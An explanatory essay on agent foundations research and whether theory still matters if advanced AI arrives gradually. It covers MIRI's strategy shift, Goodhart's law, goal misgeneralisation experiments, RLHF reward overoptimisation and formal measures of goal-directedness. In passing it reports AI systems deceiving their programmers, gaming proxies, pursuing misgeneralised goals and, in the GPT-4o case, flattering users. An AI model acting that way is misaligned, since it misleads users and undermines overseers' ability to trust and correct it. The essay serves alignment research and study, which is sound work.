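# The roles of agent foundations theory in a gradual, empirically driven transition to advanced AI

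## Agent foundations and the assumption of a single uncorrectable attempt

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on the nature of agents, goals, reasoning and abstraction. Its purpose is to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Most alignment researchers run the neural networks that companies already train, look for bad behaviour and try to train it away. Researchers in agent foundations instead ask what an agent is, and hope to prove things that would hold for any agent, whatever it runs on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the early work. MIRI says its research centred on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018.

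*Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, describes a field whose researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining but lack a shared set of concepts, theories or methods. Much of the work is therefore a search for definitions, which can seem an odd way to make AI safer. A toy example helps show why researchers look for them.

### A robot, a charger and a drain

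In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. A charger stands in the bottom right square. The square between them is an open drain, and the robot can never climb out if it falls in. The robot can go around the drain through the top row, but the floor of the middle square there is wet. When the robot tries to move right from that square, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise slides down into the drain. Every other move works as intended.

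This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. It has states (here the six squares), actions (up, down, left, right) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each state after taking an action in the current one. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each situation, such as "up from the start, then right, right and down". A utility function represents a goal by scoring outcomes. If the charger scores 1 and every other ending scores 0, the policy above has an expected utility of 0.9. Heading straight for the charger has an expected utility of 0, because the robot drops into the drain on its first move. No policy beats 0.9, because every route to the right-hand column crosses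 either the wet square or the drain.

Now suppose that nobody wrote the utility function down. A neural network controls the robot, and it has learned by trial and error to take the long way round every time. Its goal could be to reach the charger, or to reach the bottom right corner, where the charger is. Both utility functions lead to the same policy here, and they would lead to different behavior only if somebody moved the charger. Interpretability, the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, might reveal a record of the charger's position. But that record is only information, and researchers have no agreed account of what would turn it into a goal.

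This problem is worse for bigger goals. If someone defines the precise-sounding goal "make as many diamonds as possible" in terms of classical physics, and the AI system later works out that the world runs on quantum mechanics, "diamond" may no longer refer to anything. One of the field's central questions is what counts as a goal and how a goal survives a change in the agent's picture of the world.

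Another problem is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. The grid example hides this problem because the designer gives the robot a complete list of squares, and the robot's thinking happens outside the grid. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict. That world is far too large to list, and a complete model of it would have to include the system and its model, which would include the model again. The system's actions can also change the machinery that chooses its actions. If it designs a more intelligent successor, it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do, because it would then already be as intelligent. It needs a more abstract reason to trust the successor, much as people who build advanced AI do.

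*AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, a forum post on whether current AI can help with this research, describes how such questions are meant to lead to safety. Researchers would first develop a rigorous understanding of agents and optimisation, then use it to derive impossibility results and necessary conditions for alignment. Eventually, they would design architectures that stay safe even when they reflect on themselves. The original reason for taking this long route was the belief that humanity would get only one attempt, with no chance to correct mistakes.

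### One try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, lists his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Throughout, he argues that developers get only one attempt at aligning an AI system that could kill everyone on Earth if it were misaligned, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. In his view, developers therefore have to train and test systems too weak to be lethal, and then rely on the results carrying over to more capable ones.

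Yudkowsky expects much of what is learned from weaker systems not to carry over to more intelligent ones. A more intelligent system can do things that a weaker one could not, and some problems appear only when it can do them. His example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. He also supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, so a careful developer has a deadline and cannot stop at a safe level and wait.

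The drain in the grid has the same structure. A robot that learns by trial and error can learn about the other squares by visiting them, but it will never use what it learns by visiting the drain, so somebody has to know about the drain beforehand.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that alignment is still possible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks they would find those ideas themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries. The difficulty is that they need the ideas on the first try that counts, and theory is the obvious candidate for knowledge they can have before trying.

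In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky angrily denies that MIRI ever planned to prove an AI system safe by pure mathematics, and adds that mathematics could not do it even in principle. He draws a comparison with space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines. Its engineers knew the relevant physics essentially exactly and had earlier probes to learn from. The probe failed anyway, but Yudkowsky argues that it came so close because of their understanding. He writes that the same engineers would refuse to build a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because science has no good enough theory of what a finished one would look like.

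So theory, on this view, gives a one-shot project its starting point: a design that ought to work for known reasons, which careful engineering may then get to work in fact. (Yudkowsky declines to explain in that essay what MIRI's mathematics was for, so applying the point to agent foundations is an inference, though a short one.)

People disagree about how much the premise rules out. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the phrase to the first moment, if one ever comes, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a passage that came up in the discussion under *Irretrievability*, objects that having to succeed at such a moment is quite different from being unable to learn anything before it. Yudkowsky grants in *AGI Ruin* that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems,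 so the remaining disagreement is about how much of it will still hold for strong ones. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's essay does nothing to establish how much will hold for AI, and the complaint seems fair. Mars probes show that ground tests can mislead, but not how badly tests on one generation of AI will mislead about the next.

### MIRI's change of strategy

If success depends on a single attempt, theory that arrives after that attempt is useless. MIRI says its leaders had grown pessimistic by 2020 about whether its existing research directions, or the field's, would produce results in time. According to MIRI (2024), it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public warnings and governance in 2023.

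MIRI formally broke with agent foundations in June 2024, when it announced in its newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had set up the team. According to the newsletter, both became increasingly pessimistic, as AI capabilities advanced, about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

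Those are MIRI's words about Yudkowsky's view. He had written more broadly in *AGI Ruin* that the whole list of alignment problems consists of things "we are not on course to solve in practice in time". He does not single out agent foundations there, but he makes the same complaint about timing. Neither statement calls the mathematics mistaken. A MIRI staff member, answering questions under *MIRI updates*, said that the leadership lacked enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, but that he still considered its existence a net positive.

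Some readers thought the pessimism was premature. One, replying to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to the alignment problem, many of them with similar backgrounds, and concluded that success within ten years was still possible. It is reasonable to say that failure by so few people proves little, but that is hardly evidence that the next twenty would succeed.

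MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved alignment. This follows naturally from its earlier position, since anyone who still believes there will be only one attempt, but no longer believes the theory will be ready for it, has good reason to want the attempt postponed.

### What a gradual transition changes

One can also drop the other premise, that developers get only a single uncorrectable attempt. In a gradual transition, developers deploy increasingly capable systems one after another, so they can observe and correct failures before the most dangerous systems exist. This lets them iterate, which means improving an alignment method by testing it on real systems and fixing the failures they find. If the network in the grid heads for the corner instead of the charger, its developers can move the charger around during training until the problem goes away, without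 needing a theory of goals.

If AI developers get only one attempt, the only useful knowledge is what they have in advance. If they can iterate, theorists have to explain what a theorem adds to a method that engineers can simply try out. But the theory no longer has to cover everything that might go fatally wrong. It can be incomplete, address only one kind of failure, and still be useful. Researchers can also test whether its assumptions hold for real systems.

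A transition to advanced AI can be gradual, with no stage skipped, and still be fast. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the German invasion of France in 1940. The battalions came through the Ardennes one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last. AI development could likewise pass through every intermediate level of capability within a few years, and slow theoretical work would then come too late, just as it would with a sudden jump.

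Iteration also depends on the means of correction staying intact. In November 1982, NASA radioed a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix a battery problem. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further updates and the mission ended.

### How theory could help without being complete

*How theory can help AI safety*, a page on Dovetail's wiki, tries to explain how a partial theory could be useful. (In *About this wiki*, Alex Altair describes the wiki as a continual work in progress.) The page begins by acknowledging that it is very hard to see how papers on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would make programmers at OpenAI type anything different. It argues that theory can help at several levels, and that agent foundations is least likely to help at the most direct one.

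That level is direct calculation. Newton's mechanics let people compute the path of a cannonball or the height of a tide. An engineer decides how to describe the object, such as a point with a mass or a solid body that flexes, and uses the theory to calculate numbers. Dovetail does not really expect this from agent foundations.

A theory can also provide a proof of concept. E = mc² showed that matter could in principle release enormous energy well before physicists understood the mechanism, which gave them a reason to keep studying radioactivity. A mathematical description of a corrigible AI architecture, meaning one that lets its makers correct it and does not resist or manipulate them, would similarly give engineers a strong reason to build systems that fit the description.

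Theory can also show that something is impractical. Forecasters can use chaos theory and observations of the atmosphere to work out how fast their errors grow, and they grow too fast for a weather forecast a month ahead to be worth attempting. Dovetail would like a similar result for a well-known worry about AI, which is that a system might come close to maximising a utility function that imperfectly matches human values. The result would show how good or bad the future is likely to be in the long run under such a system. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on this question, but Dovetail says that no theorem yet supports any answer.

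Dovetail places most of its hope in qualitative descriptions of behaviour. Programmers prefer an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input size to one whose time grows with the cube, and they rarely need to calculate either time in seconds to make that choice. For AI, a qualitative result might show that, under reasonable assumptions, a certain kind of outcome becomes exponentially unlikely. Another might show that some way of training yields corrigible agents with a probability above zero, which later work could refine into a useful lower bound and then into advice on writing the training code.

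Better heuristics are a looser benefit than any of these. Many people in the field work from little more than the idea that understanding something helps you act well on it, and Dovetail's *Our research agenda* accordingly puts "deconfusing" researchers about AI at the centre of the group's mission. This kind of help is the hardest to check, though it is also the easiest to claim. An early contributor to the field, commenting under *What just happened*, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems now in development, and values it as an extremely fun branch of mathematics and philosophy.

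Dovetail's historical cases are famous successes picked with hindsight, and agent foundations has produced nothing comparable. But in some of these cases, the theory was useful in combination with observations. People had already observed the energy released by radioactivity when relativity suggested its source, and chaos theory implies no limit on weather forecasts until someone has measured what kind of system the weather is. With only one attempt, the most important observations would come too late, but in a gradual transition at least some of them come early.

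A proposed role for agent foundations should specify what the theory would produce, who would use it and what they would do differently, and whether it could arrive in time to affect decisions. The original role was clear about the product and the user, since the theory was meant to give whoever built the first dangerous system an understanding good enough to guide a single attempt. But the people who had sponsored the work judged that it would not arrive in time. Dovetail hopes to find a much smaller product, a qualitative theorem about which training methods tend to yield correctable agents, but has not yet done so. People who write training code would use the theorem, and it could still help if it came several generations of AI systems late.

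## Why the chance to iterate may not remove the need for theory

Developers can stop the robot in the grid from heading for the corner by moving the charger around, but they have to suspect the problem first. Until then, the robot's perfect score gives them no particular reason to move the charger.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth bases his case for theory on failures of this kind. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he grants that people can probably fix the problems they see in an AI system, or at least avoid making them worse, but he worries about the problems they cannot see. His earlier essay *Why Agent Foundations?* explains why he expects testing to miss some of these problems and why he thinks better definitions would help.

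### From proxies to true names

Together, the two essays make the following argument. Iteration repairs only the failures that someone notices. Noticing a failure requires a test, and tests usually measure a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go along with what people care about. For example, a company cannot directly measure whether an answer is good for the user, so it measures whether people rate the answer highly. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or machines optimise it. Training is a form of optimisation, and more capable systems optimise harder. The system may therefore behave in ways that score well but that nobody wants, and its developers will take the high score as a sign of success. Wentworth concludes that some concepts need what he calls a true name, a formal definition that still captures the intended concept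 under strong optimisation.

A story about a Soviet nail factory illustrates Goodhart's law. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced tiny nails like thumbtacks. They then rewarded total weight instead, and it produced heavy lumps of steel. The planners were iterating, but their second proxy was no better than their first, even though they could see from the nails what had gone wrong.

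Wentworth also admits that competitive markets and reputation eventually solved the nail problem, long before anyone had a robust mathematical account of either. People can evidently find an arrangement that withstands optimisation without being able to say precisely why it does. He replies that people also got markets and encryption wrong, repeatedly and often disastrously, and that without a mathematical account they could not tell in advance which parts mattered.

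With AI, a bad proxy can enter in two places. People may label bad behaviour as good, so the system learns to produce things that only look good. Or the labels may be right, but the system learns to pursue something else that happened to coincide with them during training, as the robot does with the corner. A true name for human values would fix the first problem, and one for a substitute such as corrigibility might too. For the second, researchers would need a definition of "goal" that is good enough for them to inspect a trained network and tell whether it has the wrong one.

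The premise that proxies fail under optimisation is rather blunt, and theorists have sharpened it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four mechanisms, following a classification that David Manheim and Garrabrant published in 2018. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the value to expect from a candidate with proxy score x is

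x × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)),

a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove and apply to language models. With equal variances, a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better candidate.

Extremal Goodhart is worse, because optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better at ten pages. Demski and Garrabrant find this kind especially scary because it tends to come without much warning. (In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. In the adversarial kind, somebody games the proxy on purpose.) *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi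 and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how common very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are. If the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, pushing the proxy further can do harm, not just stop helping.

### A leak that correlation misses

Wentworth's evidence that true names exist comes from information theory. In his example, engineers want a device whose stray radio signal reveals nothing about the signals inside it. If they only reduce the correlation between the two to zero, a clever adversary may still recover information about the internal signals with more complicated statistics, but no adversary can do so if the mutual information is zero.

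In a smaller example, the secret X is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability one third, and the device leaks Y = X². The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Since XY = X³, both XY and X average 0, so the covariance and correlation are 0. A leak test based on correlation therefore passes the device, even though Y reveals whether X is 0.

Mutual information measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. X has three equally likely values, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Y is 0 a third of the time, which leaves no uncertainty, and 1 the rest of the time, which leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.667 bits, so Y carries 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits about X. A test that requires zero mutual information therefore correctly fails the device. The definition also works against any adversary, because no processing of Y can extract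 more information about X than Y contains.

Iteration could have dealt with this device too. Once somebody noticed the leak, the engineers could have added a second test for correlation between X² and Y, which is 1 here. The two tests would catch any leak from a three-valued secret into a two-valued signal. In general, a secret with m possible values and a signal with n need (m − 1)(n − 1) such tests, so patching a tiny system soon ends. With 256 values on each side, it takes 65,025 tests, and far more if the leak only shows up in sequences of signals. Engineers who add one test per successful attack will take a long time to cover every case, while the definition covers them all at once.

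This example somewhat overstates how useful theory is, though. Zero mutual information between the secret and the radio signal implies nothing about what leaks through the power supply, so the engineers still have to know which signals to worry about. The example also shows only that one concept has a true name, and "goal" and "human values" may not have one. Wentworth sets a strict test for any candidate definition. Researchers should show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. They do not yet agree on a definition of "goal" to test.

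### Where experimenters got their questions

Manheim, the co-author of the Goodhart classification, writes in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety* (2023) that many machine-learning safety agendas investigate issues that foundational researchers identified years earlier, and that current mathematical research could identify issues for later agendas to investigate. On this view, theorists aid iteration by telling experimenters which failures to look for.

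The post gives no examples, which a reader complained about. Manheim then offered some, including goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. He said researchers had predicted and investigated it as Goodhart's law.

The first experimental demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner and still went there after the cheese was moved. This is almost exactly the case of the robot and its charger. They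 also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it.

Their account of where the idea came from mostly supports Manheim. They trace public discussion of the worry to 2016 writings by Yudkowsky and Christiano. They say that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) and an essay by Mikulik were perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between failures of goals and failures of capability. The 2019 paper analyses trained models that are themselves optimisers and may be optimising for something other than the training objective. Garrabrant, of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, was one of its authors. Even the maze experiment came from a 2020 post by Hubinger.

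So the experiments did grow out of the theory, though they came from this thinking about learned optimisers and not from Goodhart's law, as Manheim said. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the paper by Shah and colleagues that named the phenomenon, also drops part of the theory, namely the assumption that the model has to search explicitly for ways to reach its objective.

Machine-learning researchers had long known that systems fail on unfamiliar data. But Langosco and colleagues write that earlier work had largely failed to distinguish an agent that acts incompetently from one that competently does the wrong thing, and that the second can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Although machine-learning researchers might have drawn this distinction on their own, it seems to have been a real contribution.

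Other readers raised a better objection to Manheim, that these successes were conceptual and not mathematical. One wrote that early work on deception and Goodhart's law was not mathematics, and asked why anyone should expect mathematics in particular to help. Manheim answered that this reading of "mathematical" was too narrow, because almost all of today's agent foundations is the same work that was called mathematical AI research five to seven years earlier. He was happy for people to call it foundational conceptual research instead.

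The papers mostly support the objectors. Hubinger and colleagues offer definitions and arguments in prose. Langosco and colleagues borrow a formal measure of whether behaviour is goal-directed, but they check it only in a small grid and note that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. The Goodhart classification is closer to mathematics. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant gave mathematical formulations of its four kinds. But Gao and colleagues used the classification to interpret their measurements, and they found the curves that fit those measurements by trying different formulas. This history is good evidence that it helps to think hard about failures before they appear, but much weaker evidence that it helps to prove theorems about them.

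### When repair is enough

The same experiments by Gao and colleagues give some idea of how far repair can go. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans and trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, as proxies for it. As the language model optimised a proxy, its gold score first rose and then fell. If d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, the gold score follows

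R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where the researchers fit α and β to the data. Now suppose that developers split the training into k rounds, and collect fresh ratings and train a new proxy for each. Every round covers a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same, the k rounds add up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Repair therefore gains βd log k. For a given distance, going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. Repair does not reduce the losses that show up in α, such as those from regressional Goodhart.

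Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. The damage from over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they kept the ratings from all earlier rounds. For most methods the gains got smaller after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever they tried.

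This is encouraging for iteration, but in both experiments the gold model is right by definition and supplies every new rating, so each round can expose the previous round's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the ratings and what people intend, which is where Wentworth expects failures to go unnoticed. They also warn that their curves may no longer hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

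A similar gap appeared at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

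Iteration worked here in that the repair was fast. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday its staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. They also started adding tests for sycophancy to the release process.

But the case also fits Wentworth's argument. Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because these results were positive. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. People caught the failure because it became obvious within days of ordinary use. A subtler tendency to please could plausibly have passed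 the same checks and stayed in the model.

Whether a failure stays hidden has little to do with how severe it is. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theorem about an agent that can either stay at a means or move on to an end. The end is worth a large reward M, but a long wait follows. If the proxy mistakenly credits the means with M/20 per step, and reaching the end and waiting takes well over twenty steps, then the policy that scores best on the proxy never leaves the means. This small error in the proxy ruins the outcome, but the failure is easy to spot. If the means is collecting keys and the end is opening doors, developers can easily see that the agent never opens a door and retrain it.

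In harder cases, the repair itself makes failures less visible. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He thinks RLHF works in much the same way, since it fixes some problems but also selects for whatever human raters systematically overlook. Other harms take too long to show up in a test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

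*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which endlessly optimising a proxy that omits some of what a person values will drive the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. It also shows that letting the person update the proxy over time can give better results. A real person can make such updates only for losses they notice. Repeatedly fixing problems should therefore be enough when failures show up early, in something people already watch, and while the damage is still reversible. It also helps if developers keep some tests out of training, because a test that nobody optimises against stays informative for longer.

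A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that iteration works to varying degrees. Fields differ in how good and how prompt their feedback is, and researchers can often reformulate a problem that looks untestable so that they can experiment on it. That seems right, and it suggests a more modest job for theory than finding true names. In the maze with the cheese, researchers could test a worry about future AI systems and reduce the failure because everyone could see where the cheese was. For a system with less obvious aims, researchers first have to decide what would count as evidence that it has a goal at all.

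## Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one answer to what counts as evidence of a goal. He held that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system to the extent that this helps them predict its behaviour. He called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples based on Daniel Dennett's. Someone could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but they would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it gets too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, would be an enormous list of apparently arbitrary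 numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal.

Developers could apply this idea to any system they can watch, but they would first have to decide how to derive predictions from a goal and how accurate those predictions have to be. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) settles both points with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

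### From a utility function to a score

A goal alone does not predict behaviour, because an agent can pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore start with a utility function and consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy (the measure of uncertainty behind the leak calculation in the previous section). Such a policy builds in the goal and a degree of competence, and assumes as little as possible about anything else. They then find the policy in this set that best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score of a blind guess:

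MEG(π, U) = max over q in Q(U) of E[ Σ ( log q(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function and Q(U) is the set of most random policies. The sum runs over the system's decisions. At each decision, q(a | s) is the probability under q of the action a that the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of available actions. E averages over the situations and actions that π produces.

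In the paper's main example, a mouse in the middle of a small grid sees a block of cheese, which is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

With a single decision like this, the most random policies choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β describes how rational the agent is. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the better action more reliably. The policy that best predicts this mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = log 2 (all logarithms here are natural). Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip scores log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50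 + 0.69 = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best policy predicts this with certainty and scores 0, so the mouse's MEG is 0.69.

These numbers measure evidence. Over ten trials, the perfect mouse's behaviour is 1,024 times as likely if it is going for the cheese as if it is choosing at random. For the other mouse, the typical figure is about seven.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. This matters because doubling every utility does not change what an agent prefers. If they had fixed β at 1, the perfect mouse would have looked more goal-directed when the cheese was worth 2 (a log-probability of −0.018) than when it was worth 1 (−0.13). In MEG, the best β halves when the utilities double, so the predictions stay the same.

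They also prove that a policy of choosing uniformly at random scores 0, and that no policy can score more than the sum of log n over all its decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches that maximum if it is the only optimal one, so larger problems allow higher scores. Suppose the robot with the charger and the drain has exactly four moves. Its route round the drain is then the only optimal policy, and each move is a choice among four options, which contributes log 4 = 1.39 to the score. A tenth of the time, the robot slides into the drain before its last move, and that move no longer matters. An average of 3.9 moves therefore count, and the score is 3.9 × 1.39 = 5.4.

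But the robot gets the same score for reaching the corner. MEG can show that the robot is pursuing something that fits both descriptions, but not which description is right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations a system encounters, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early choice sends them to different places.

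Means and ends are similarly hard to separate. If a system can affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, another of their theorems implies that the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. A high score for acquiring something therefore does not show whether the system wants it for its own sake. The theorem could still be useful in a gradual transition, because a system with aims for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow, so developers would not have to wait a week for evidence.

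### Zeros and minus signs

A system always scores 0 for a utility function whose value it cannot affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy chooses actions uniformly, which predicts the system's behaviour no better than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) question such cases in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, and argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on what the modeller means by affecting the outcome. The formula gives 0 for the black hole too, because no policy does better than any other. Still, they are right that a mouse may strongly want cheese even when none is in reach. MacDermott and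 colleagues agree that a low score may reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of goals.

The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 fits a policy with β = −log 2 and also scores 0.19. The paper's defence is that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and that the score could be given a minus sign whenever a policy does worse than chance. Anyone using the measure for safety would need that sign, because without it a system that reliably harms its users gets the same score as one that reliably protects them.

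Even with the sign, the runaway mouse could want the cheese but be wrong about where it is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this problem is worse for AI. People can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a fight or a mate), and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, researchers are often unsure about both its beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

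### When nobody knows the goal

Developers might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change what its users like, but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose some variables, such as the users' later preferences, and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. In the mouse example, there are effectively only three such functions: the mouse likes getting the cheese, dislikes it or does not care.

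Using more variables risks finding a goal in anything. A robot that bumps into the same wall all day is optimal if its utility function rewards bumping into that wall. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the variables, although they mention that one could also penalise complicated utility functions. They conclude that scoring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative. Somebody has to decide which effects of the text to measure, and a system pursuing an effect nobody thought of will get a misleadingly low score. The measure can therefore miss a failure for the same reason that people do, which is Wentworth's problem again.

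Their experiments show a milder version of the problem. They used CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns in which an agent tries to reach the top right corner without being blown off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the optimal policy each time. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 with four squares. An easier goal gives weaker evidence of purpose because more policies do well at it by luck. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

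The search is also imperfect. With a single goal square, it found a score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward, because the method only guarantees a lower bound. Scores also depend on how an agent makes mistakes. An agent that made a tenth of its choices at random scored just 2.4 for the true reward. This is probably because the policies in Q(U) make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a random move next to a cliff can be a very serious mistake.

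To compute MEG, researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, and "Measuring Goal-Directedness" says the calculation may be intractable for large problems. A small grid meets both conditions, but a company's coding assistant that works in thousands of other people's codebases is far from meeting them.

### What an observer has to supply

Other researchers have built definitions from similar ideas, and they differ mostly in what the observer has to know or assume beforehand.

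The method of Orseau and colleagues requires a list of possible goals and a list of possible mechanisms, or "devices", which are direct rules from inputs to outputs. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is one of the balloons and it takes a best move most of the time. If it is a device, it reacts only to its last move and to what is in front of it, which still allows 4²⁴ different rules, or about 280 trillion. They give the two explanations equal prior probability, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities based on the triangle's path.

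When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps on a route to the blue balloon that needed only 36, since even a clumsy path there is hard to explain as a simple reaction. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds overwhelmingly favoured a device. In another run, it set off for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. A device explained this path far better if the agents on the observer's list could never switch goals, but an agent explained it far better once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional switches. The result therefore depended partly on the observer's list as well as the triangle's path. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe their probability as subjective.

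Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but only by accident, since the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse changes direction. The paper proves that, under suitable assumptions, an algorithm can use the results of such interventions to work out which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

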